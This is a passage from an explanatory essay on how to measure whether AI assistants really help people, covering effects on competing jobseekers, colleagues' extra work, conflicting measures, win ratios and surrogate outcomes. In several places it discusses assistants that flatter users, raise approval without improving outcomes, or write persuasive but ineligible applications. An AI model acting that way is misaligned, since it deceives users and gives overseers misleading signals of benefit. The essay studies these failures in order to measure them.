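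Employers are third parties too, and better writing might have tricked them into hiring worse workers. They rated workers from both groups at about 8.84 out of 10. But only about one in 14 of the hires in the assisted group was an extra one. If employers had rated those extra workers a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.07, which is within the margin of error. (van Inwegen and colleagues say they could probably have detected extra hires who were 0.2 standard deviations worse, which looks optimistic for this reason.)

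The study couldn't measure whether the 240 took jobs from others. The researchers expect this effect to have been small, and perhaps welcome, because newcomers struggle against established workers. The loss may well have been small for each established worker, but the total could still be 240 jobs, spread over so many rivals that nobody would notice it in any one person's record.

Competition is just as strong on Freelancer.com. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied two fields of work on the site, where a typical job attracted about 50 applications. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter for a specific job. Members used it for about one in six of all letters, and sent more than three-quarters of its drafts within a minute.

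Access to the button raised a member's chance of a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, by 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2%. Cui and colleagues treat this estimate as only suggestive, because it depends heavily on the assumption that members with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend. The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work didn't visibly change. If the button helped its users, it probably did so mostly by displacing other applicants, as in the invented example. But a before-and-after comparison could miss a small rise in hiring, and it doesn't show whether employers found better or worse matches.

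The button also affected people who didn't press it. Before the launch, applicants who tailored their letters to the job got more callbacks. Afterwards, this advantage shrank by 52% overall, by 70% for letters generated with the button and by 36% for the rest. Some of the rest may have come from ChatGPT, but applicants who still tailored each letter by hand gained less from doing so.

Employers meanwhile gave 22% more weight to applicants' reputation scores, which reflect past work on the site, when deciding whom to contact. Cui and colleagues note that this could favour established workers over newcomers. Writing help may thus have moved jobs towards newcomers in the market with the 2021 tool and away from them on Freelancer. The 2021 tool corrected what people had written about themselves, whereas Freelancer's button wrote the text for them, so employers on Freelancer had more reason to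 stop relying on what applicants submitted.

### Randomly assigning towns as well as people

Researchers can measure interference by randomly assigning AI access to whole groups of people who compete mainly with one another. In the invented example, they would give AI to everyone in some towns and to nobody in others, and would find 10 hires per 100 applicants in both sets of towns.

Researchers learn more if they also vary the share of applicants who use AI from town to town. In towns where half the applicants have AI, non-users get jobs 6% of the time, compared with 10% in towns without it, so the loss to third parties is 4 percentage points. Users in the same towns gain 4 points over people in towns without AI.

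In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues studied a French programme that helped young, educated people find work. For each of 235 local job markets, they randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers who would be offered the programme at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly chose who got the offer. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and some seem to have come at the expense of jobseekers who weren't offered help, especially where jobs were scarce. They conclude that the programme had very little net benefit.

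Online advice can also make its users compete with one another. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) gave unemployed people a web page that listed vacancies and recommended occupations, and a larger share of people got it in some regions than in others. Where fewer than half had it, users' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5% to 9.5%. Where more people had it, the researchers found that users harmed one another's chances by applying for similar jobs. A chatbot that recommends the same few careers to millions of people could have the same effect. A small trial would miss this effect because it appears only when many people follow the advice.

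Assigning whole towns requires a larger sample than assigning individuals because people in the same town are affected by the same local conditions. Suppose a study covers 100 towns with 1,000 jobseekers each, and outcomes within a town have a correlation of just 0.01. The design effect, calculated with the formula used for the Nairobi clinics, is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The 100,000 jobseekers would then provide only as much information as about 9,100 whose outcomes were uncorrelated.

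AI adds another problem, because people in the towns without it can open ChatGPT anyway. Freelancers also compete with people around the world, so their market isn't limited to one town. A site like Freelancer could instead turn its writing tool on for all applicants in some fields of work and off in others.

Varying the share also matters for quarrels, because both people may ask an assistant. Suppose both are partly at fault, and they make up if at least one apologises. Suppose also that each independently apologises 75% of the time after critical advice and 50% after flattering advice, the rates in Cheng and colleagues' letters.

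| Who got flattering advice | Chance that at least one apologises |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 94% |
| One | 1 − 0.25 × 0.50 = 88% |
| Both | 1 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 75% |

If the assistant flatters one person in a pair, the outcome falls by only about 6 percentage points, because the other person will usually apologise instead. If it flatters both, the outcome falls by a further 12 or 13 points. A trial that gave the assistant to only one person in each pair would therefore understate the harm when both people use an assistant.

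### Work passed to colleagues

At work, the third party is often whoever has to read what the assistant wrote. Fortune (2025) reports on a survey of 1,150 American employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but doesn't help to get the task done. Forty per cent said they had come across some in the past month. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the researchers argue that workslop moves effort from the person who sends it to the person who has to interpret, correct or redo it.

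A measure of time on task can show a saving even when the work takes more time overall. If a manager saves 40 minutes by using AI to write a report, but four colleagues each need an extra 15 minutes to understand it, the company loses 20 minutes. A study that timed only the manager would record a 40-minute saving. Similarly, programmers who open twice as many pull requests leave more for others to review.

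The survey's estimate of the cost of workslop is shaky. The Decoder reports it as $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But $186 a month for 10,000 people comes to $22 million a year, so the two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% who receive workslop. BetterUp, one of the organisations behind the survey, sells a service that it says turns spending on AI into better performance.

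Recipients also have to guess which work came from AI. BetterUp reports that employees *believe* they received workslop and estimate that it makes up 15.4% of the work they get. Some colleagues' reports were confusing before ChatGPT too, and the survey doesn't measure how much worse the problem has become. In a separate survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, described in the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, 55% said they had passed off AI-generated material as their own. Recipients may therefore fail to recognize some AI work and blame AI for some bad human work.

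Companies could better measure the extra work AI tools create for other people by randomly giving the tools to whole teams and recording how long everyone on the team spends on a project, including time spent checking and redoing work. Since much of a team's work goes to its own members, this would capture much of the extra work that a study of individual writers leaves out, though it would still miss the effect on customers and other departments.

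### Whom an assistant should serve

It seems that an assistant should be judged by what it does for its user. Someone applying for a job would be right to stop using an assistant that wrote her a weaker cover letter out of concern for the other applicants. Nobody expects a friend who checks her spelling to consider them, and it would be hard to trust an adviser who kept weighing her interests against those of strangers.

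That is a good argument about how an assistant should behave, but a claim about society has to count more people. In the invented job market, the right figure is 8 points for an applicant deciding whether to use AI when half of the others do, but zero for a government deciding whether to buy AI for every jobseeker to reduce unemployment. A company can truthfully tell applicants that its assistant improves their chances, but to claim that the assistant puts more people in work, it has to count everyone who was hired.

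Researchers can report the user's gains and other applicants' losses separately and leave readers to decide how to weigh them. Counting the losses doesn't imply that they matter as much as the gains, or that the assistant did anything wrong. Losing a fair competition is also different from being lied to or unjustly blamed, even if both leave someone equally worse off.

A user's interests are less opposed to the other person's in a quarrel than in a competition for a job. Most people who ask about a fight with their sister want to stay on good terms with her, so an assistant that explains her side may serve them better, even if they give it a lower rating at the time. Cheng and colleagues suggest that uncritical approval may leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice. Testing this would require a comparison group that gets no advice and a follow-up with both people in each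 quarrel some months later.

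## What to do when the measures disagree

A study that follows both people in a quarrel will have at least two results, which may conflict. Any two of the measures in the nine cases may also conflict. The table scores each measure on the five questions asked at the start. The scores are rough, and a careful study can improve on some of them.

| Measure | Does it track benefit? | Cost | Wait | Can the assistant move it without helping? | What it leaves out |
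|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known right answers | Well, for stated needs | Low | Minutes | Hardly | Needs that nobody stated |
| Time on task | Well, if people would have done the work anyway | High | Hours or days | Hardly with a clock, easily with users' estimates | Effort, and jobs that people hold back |
| Expert grading | Fairly well | High | Weeks | Yes, if it shapes the notes | Whatever nobody wrote down |
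| Judgment by results | Badly for one case, well for many | Low | Until the result arrives | Hardly, if researchers count results | Rare disasters |
| Well-being scales | Fairly well, but they barely register one conversation | Medium | Weeks | Somewhat | People who stop answering |
| Reported regret | Badly where users hold false beliefs | Low | Weeks to years | Easily | People who never learn what they missed |
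| Return visits | Badly where faults stay hidden | Very low | Days to months | Easily | People who left because their problem was solved |
| Administrative records | Well, for the event recorded | Low, after setting up access | Months to years | Hardly, unless AI writes the records | Anything the office doesn't need |
| Effects on other people | Well, for the people followed | High | Weeks to months | Hardly | People whom researchers can't trace |

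No measure does well on all five questions. Measures that an assistant can hardly influence, such as correct answers, time taken and payments, each cover a narrow part of a person's life. Well-being scales cover much more, but people's answers can change without any change in their lives.

The table also helps readers judge how strong the evidence is when measures agree. A false belief can lead a user to approve of the assistant, return to it and feel no regret, so three good results may reflect one error. A clock and a payroll record go wrong for unrelated reasons, so agreement between them is much stronger evidence. Researchers who can use only two measures should choose two that go wrong for different reasons.

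### Finding the cause of a conflict

Five things commonly make measures disagree. It makes sense to check them in this order because the early checks mostly need data researchers already have, and data can't settle the last one.

1. Too few people. A significant result on one measure and a non-significant result on another may not conflict at all. Suppose an assistant raises approval by 0.30 standard deviations, give or take 0.10, and the outcome by 0.10, give or take 0.25. If different people supplied the two results, the gap is 0.20, give or take √(0.10² + 0.25²) = 0.27, so the true effects could be equal. If the same people supplied both, the calculation also has to allow for the correlation between their answers.

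2. Different times. In the month-long trial of friendlier and colder chatbots, people found the friendly ones less engaging as the weeks went by. A rating from the first day and an outcome from the last could therefore differ even if both were accurate. Repeating the early measure at the later date would show whether this was the reason.

3. Different people. Records may cover everybody in a study when only a third of them answer the survey. Researchers can recalculate both effects for the people who have both measures, and see whether the conflict disappears.

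4. A measure that the assistant has moved. It may have lengthened the notes that experts grade, or persuaded users that all is well. Comparing both measures with a third that the assistant can't reach may show which one to distrust.

5. Different conceptions of benefit. Someone can become richer and less happy, and then both measures are right. Researchers have to report both or decide how to weigh them.

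A conflict can have several causes at once, so finding one is no reason to skip the rest.

### Fewer clinical errors without clear gains for patients

In Nairobi, Korom and colleagues found similar relative reductions in treatment errors and in patients who didn't feel better, but only the reduction in treatment errors was statistically significant. There were more answered follow-up calls than physician-graded visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered said they didn't feel better. A study needs far more people to detect a change in an outcome this rare.

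A rough calculation shows why patients' answers were unlikely to resolve the disagreement. Treatment errors fell by 8 percentage points, but most patients recover despite an error. If one in 20 patients who avoid an error feels better as a result, the share who feel better rises by 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 points. Detecting the matching fall in the share who don't feel better, from 4.3% to 3.9%, takes about 38,500 patients per group, even before allowing for patients who share a clinician.

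Timing and nonresponse may also have contributed. The physicians graded the visit itself, whereas patients answered eight days later, too soon for some benefits to appear. The physicians graded a random sample of all visits, but fewer than four in ten patients answered the call. That share was almost identical in the two groups, which is reassuring. A further check would be to compare the visit grades of patients who answered with those of patients who didn't.

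The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. Korom and colleagues report that some clinicians were used to writing up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have gone to collect medicine. A warning from the tool at that point could improve the notes without changing the medicine the patient received. Penda coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, but some may still have waited until afterwards.

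The conflict looks sharper in the follow-up trial by Agweyu and colleagues, where notes improved a great deal and treatment failures didn't clearly change. Some of the tool's advice may have been unhelpful. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, but not the rest. The most likely reading of both studies is that care improved less than the grades suggest and patients benefited too little for studies of this size to detect, though they may not have benefited at all.

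### Time savings without higher pay

Danish chatbot users reported saving 3% of their working hours, while pay records ruled out an average pay rise of more than 2%. These figures conflict only if workers receive more than two-thirds of the value of the time they save. Nobody knows what share they receive, so the first check removes much of the conflict.

The measures may also disagree because pay responds slowly. The disagreement can't come from measuring different people, because the researchers linked each person's answers to that person's pay. A chatbot's flattery can't change payroll records, but using a chatbot may well lead people to overestimate the time it saves, as seems to have happened to METR's developers. A worker who spends the saved time resting has also gained something that pay doesn't measure.

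The self-reported 3% is the weaker of the two figures, so the most useful next step would be to time a random sample of these workers' tasks with and without a chatbot. More years of pay records would help only with the question of delay.

### One main measure with limits on harm

Researchers can also decide before a study how they will handle a conflict between measures. The simplest way is to name one primary measure and set a limit on how much worse each of the others may get.

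Naming the main measure in advance stops researchers from picking whichever one came out best. If a study tests nine unrelated measures at the 5% significance level and the assistant affects none of them, there is a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) that at least one result will be statistically significant.

A limit on harm might be that well-being must not fall by more than 0.1 standard deviations. To meet it, the study's 95% confidence interval for the effect must lie entirely above −0.1. Finding "no significant fall" isn't enough, because a tiny study would nearly always produce that result even if the assistant were harmful. If the assistant has no effect on well-being, researchers need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of meeting this limit. Each extra limit makes a harmless assistant more likely to fail. With three unrelated limits and an 80% chance of meeting each, it would meet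 all three only 51% of the time.

The weak point of this approach is that it treats every result within the limit alike. Even if researchers knew the true effects exactly, an assistant that improved the primary measure by 0.02 and lowered well-being by 0.09 would pass, while one that improved the primary measure by 0.5 and lowered well-being by 0.11 would fail. Most people would probably prefer the second assistant.

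### Weighted scores

A weighted score lets a large gain make up for a small loss. Suppose an assistant raises task success by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers well-being by 0.2. If task success has weight w and well-being has the rest:

overall effect = w × 0.3 − (1 − w) × 0.2

| Weight on task success | Gain from task success | Loss from well-being | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
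| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.04 | +0.20 |

The assistant's gains and losses cancel out when task success has a weight of 0.4, so only people who give task success more weight than that should favour the assistant.

The weakness of weighting is that people disagree about the weights. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, say that this disagreement has held back weighted measures in heart research, even though everyone there agrees that death is the worst outcome. Researchers can avoid choosing a weight by publishing the break-even weight and letting readers compare it with their own. They should also report its uncertainty. If the loss of well-being could be between 0.1 and 0.3, the break-even weight could be between 0.25 and 0.5.

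The weights also depend on who took part, because the effects are in standard deviations. If researchers recruited a group whose well-being scores varied twice as much, the same loss in points would be only 0.1 standard deviations. The break-even weight would then fall from 0.4 to 0.25, even though the assistant had the same effect on each person.

Combining outcomes without weights doesn't solve the problem, because it treats them as equally important. Many heart trials measure the time until a patient's first event, whether that is a death or a routine operation. Pocock and colleagues give the example of CLEAR, a trial of the cholesterol drug bempedoic acid. Its positive result came from fewer heart attacks and fewer operations to reopen arteries, while deaths from cardiovascular disease were slightly more common with the drug.

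### Comparing people in pairs

Pocock, Ariti and colleagues (2012), in *The win ratio*, proposed a method that needs a ranking of outcomes instead of weights. They first matched patients with similar risks, but researchers now usually compare everyone in the treatment group with everyone in the control group. In each pair, the person who did better on the most important outcome wins. If the two are level, the researchers move on to the next outcome, and if they are level on everything, the pair is a tie. Then:

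win ratio = pairs that the treated person won ÷ pairs that the treated person lost

The PARTNER trial compared standard care with a new way of replacing heart valves, in two groups of 179 patients each. Pairing every patient in one group with every patient in the other gives 32,041 pairs. The researchers ranked death first and readmission to hospital second, and the new treatment won 1.87 pairs for each one it lost. An analysis that counted only each patient's first event would have left out 61 deaths, because those patients had been readmitted before they died.

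Nobody would dispute the ranking in this case, but people often would for AI assistants, and the ranking can decide the result. For example, an assistant might raise the share of people who complete a task from 60% to 75%, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and lower well-being by 0.2 standard deviations. The table assumes that the two measures are unrelated and that no two people have the same well-being score.

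| | Task success ranked first | Well-being ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Won on the first measure | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Lost on the first measure | 15.0% | 55.6% |
| Won on the second measure | 24.4% | 0% |
| Lost on the second measure | 30.6% | 0% |
| Win ratio | 54.4 ÷ 45.6 = 1.19 | 44.4 ÷ 55.6 = 0.80 |

The assistant wins or loses depending on which measure is ranked first. When well-being comes first, task success has no effect on the result, because the well-being score is graded so finely that it decides every pair. Researchers can give task success some influence by requiring a minimum difference in well-being for a win. In EMPULSE, a trial of a heart-failure drug, a difference of less than five points on a symptom questionnaire counted as a tie.

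In *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023) object that the win ratio ignores ties and gives every level of the ranking the same weight. A treatment that wins 2% of pairs, loses 1% and ties the rest has a win ratio of 2, the same as one that wins 60% and loses 30%. Pocock and colleagues' 2024 review therefore recommends also reporting the win difference, which is 1 percentage point in the first case and 30 in the second. The objection about weights, that a pair won on mood counts as much as a pair won on survival, is harder to answer.

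The result can therefore come almost entirely from the softest measure. In TRILUMINATE, 350 patients with a leaking heart valve received either catheter repair or medicine alone. The win ratio was 1.48 in favour of the repair, but the win difference was 0.8 points for death or valve surgery, −3.0 for hospital stays and 14.4 for a questionnaire about the patients' health. The patients knew which treatment they had received, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. Users of an AI assistant nearly always know they have used it, so a study that ranked a well-being scale last could have the same problem. Publishing the win difference at each level would at least make the problem visible.

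### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

Some conflicts arise because researchers have used an early measure, called a surrogate, to predict a late outcome that is still unknown. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is good enough if, among people with the same surrogate result, the late outcome does not depend on whether they received the treatment. This requires the treatment to affect the late outcome only through the surrogate.

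Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use this criterion to combine several early measures into one prediction. They start with older data that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and work out how well each early measure predicts the late one. They then apply the prediction to everyone in a new experiment and compare the two groups' averages. With one early measure and a straight-line relationship, this gives:

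predicted late effect = b × effect on the early measure

Here b is the increase in the late outcome associated with one extra point on the early measure in the older data. The method requires a fair comparison in the new experiment, Prentice's criterion, and older data in which the same early results lead to the same late outcomes as in the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested whether short-term results could predict long-term effects, using GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. They set aside the later results from Riverside and predicted them using data from three other places. From a year and a half of data on jobs, earnings and welfare, they predicted that the programme would raise average employment over nine years by 6.1 percentage points, and the actual increase was 6.4 points. If they had assumed that the average effect in the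 first year and a half would continue, they would have predicted 11.7 points.

This impressive result depended on its assumptions. Without Prentice's criterion, the same early data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Researchers running a new trial usually can't test the criterion, because they don't yet have the late outcomes. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* also explains that a surrogate that worked for one treatment may fail for another, so a surrogate that worked for last year's assistant may not work for the next one.

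### An assistant that raises approval directly

Approval is easy to collect, but it fails Prentice's criterion for a surrogate when an assistant can raise it without helping. In the invented travel example, the warm version of the assistant raised approval by 0.6 points and lowered trip scores by 2. Suppose the company has a year of records from the plain version, in which each extra point of approval went with 5 extra points on the trip score because people mostly approved of sound advice. From those records, the company would predict that the warm version raises trip scores by 5 × 0.6 = 3 points.

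The table shows how this could be so wrong.

| Change in the warm version | Effect on approval | Predicted effect on trip score | True effect on trip score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better advice | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Warmth | +0.5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Users check the advice less | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Total | +0.6 | +3.0 | −2.0 |

The prediction would be six times too high even without the third row. When that row is included, the prediction has the wrong sign, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The company can see the failure once the trip scores arrive. Users of the plain version gave an average rating of 5.2 and had an average trip score of 73. The warm version's average rating of 5.8 therefore predicts a trip score of 76, but its users averaged 71.

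Adding a second early measure can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement that attracts clicks from people who have no interest in buying. Clicks alone would greatly overstate the advertisement's effect on sales, but a prediction that also used time spent on the seller's website would be closer. The travel company could similarly record whether people had the right documents a week before they left. Suppose that when both measures are used, having the right documents adds 40 points to the predicted trip score and each point of approval adds only 1. If the warm version reduces the share of people with the right documents by 5 percentage points, the predicted effect becomes 1 × 0.6 − 40 × 0.05 = −1.4. This is still not −2, but the company would no longer expect a benefit.

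Technology companies have a lot of experience with such predictions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that effects rarely change sign over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, decisions based on the first two weeks would have matched decisions based on two months in 95% of cases. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome they want to predict.

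This is only partly reassuring for AI assistants, because the late outcome in such experiments is usually something like daily use. The results therefore show that early use predicts later use, not benefit. Early use can also fail to predict later use when a change affects the quality of what people see. When Facebook turned off some of its quality rules for a random group of users, including one against clickbait, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Making an assistant more flattering seems more like this kind of change than like adding a button.

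Sigerson and colleagues also warn about "metric gaming". Activity after 7 days might predict activity after 60 days, but stop predicting it once a company starts sending everyone a notification on the seventh day. Training an assistant on approval could break the link between approval and benefit in the same way. The researchers conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate.

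### A measurement plan for one assistant

Suppose a charity helps poor households apply for a discount on their water bills and wants to know whether to replace its web guide with an AI assistant. The water company must grant the discount to every household that qualifies, so applicants don't compete with one another. The charity will randomly assign 1,000 households to the assistant and 1,000 to the guide. The prices and results in this example are invented.

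Immediate approval is a rating from 1 to 7 that people give straight after using the assistant or the guide. The primary measure is whether the water company's records show a discount within 12 weeks. The charity also sets two limits on harm. Well-being must not be more than 0.15 standard deviations lower with the assistant than with the guide, and staff must not spend more than five extra minutes per household on the helpline.

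The assistant could still move the primary measure by writing persuasive applications for households that don't qualify. So two caseworkers will check 200 applications against the households' documents, without knowing which group each application came from.

The charity needs about 790 households per group to detect a rise from 50% to 57% in the share with a discount, and about 700 per group to test the limit on well-being. It enrols 1,000 per group because it expects a fifth of them to skip the last survey.

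| Dates | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2–27 November 2026 | Try out the surveys and publish the plan | $3,000 |
| 11 January–5 March 2027 | Enrol households, measure well-being and collect ratings | 2,000 × $10 = $20,000 |
| 5 April–28 May 2027 | Survey each household 12 weeks after it joined | 1,600 × $10 = $16,000 |
| 1–18 June 2027 | Obtain the water company's records and add up helpline time | $9,000 |
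| 21 June–9 July 2027 | Check 200 applications twice, at 20 minutes each | 133 hours × $45 = $6,000 |
| 13–31 March 2028 | Obtain the records again to see who still has the discount | $3,000 |
| Throughout | Pay a part-time researcher | $42,000 |
| **Total** | | **$99,000** |

The charity will use the same version of the assistant until 28 May, because otherwise it would be testing a series of assistants. The published plan also states what the charity will do about each kind of conflict between the measures. If approval rises but discounts don't, it will keep the web guide. If discounts rise but the study can't rule out too large a fall in well-being, it will enrol more households before deciding.

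Suppose the results in July are as follows. Approval is 0.5 standard deviations higher with the assistant than with the guide. The share of households with a discount is 56% with the assistant and 50% with the guide, a difference of 6 points (interval 1.6 to 10.4). The caseworkers find equally few mistaken applications in both groups, and helpline time hasn't changed. Well-being is 0.06 standard deviations lower with the assistant (interval −0.16 to 0.04).

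The assistant narrowly failed to meet the limit on well-being, although the study hasn't shown that it does any harm. The first cause to check is too small a sample, before the charity debates whether a discount is worth a slightly worse mood. Enrolling another 2,000 households would cost about $36,000 in payments. If the estimate stayed the same, the interval would narrow to between −0.13 and 0.01, and the assistant would meet the limit.

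The charity may well be using a newer assistant by March 2028, but the second set of records will still show how well having a discount after 12 weeks predicts having one after a year. If the prediction is good, the next trial could stop at 12 weeks. It would still need the caseworkers' check, because an assistant that won discounts for households that don't qualify would look good at 12 weeks, even though those households could lose the discount at the company's next eligibility review.
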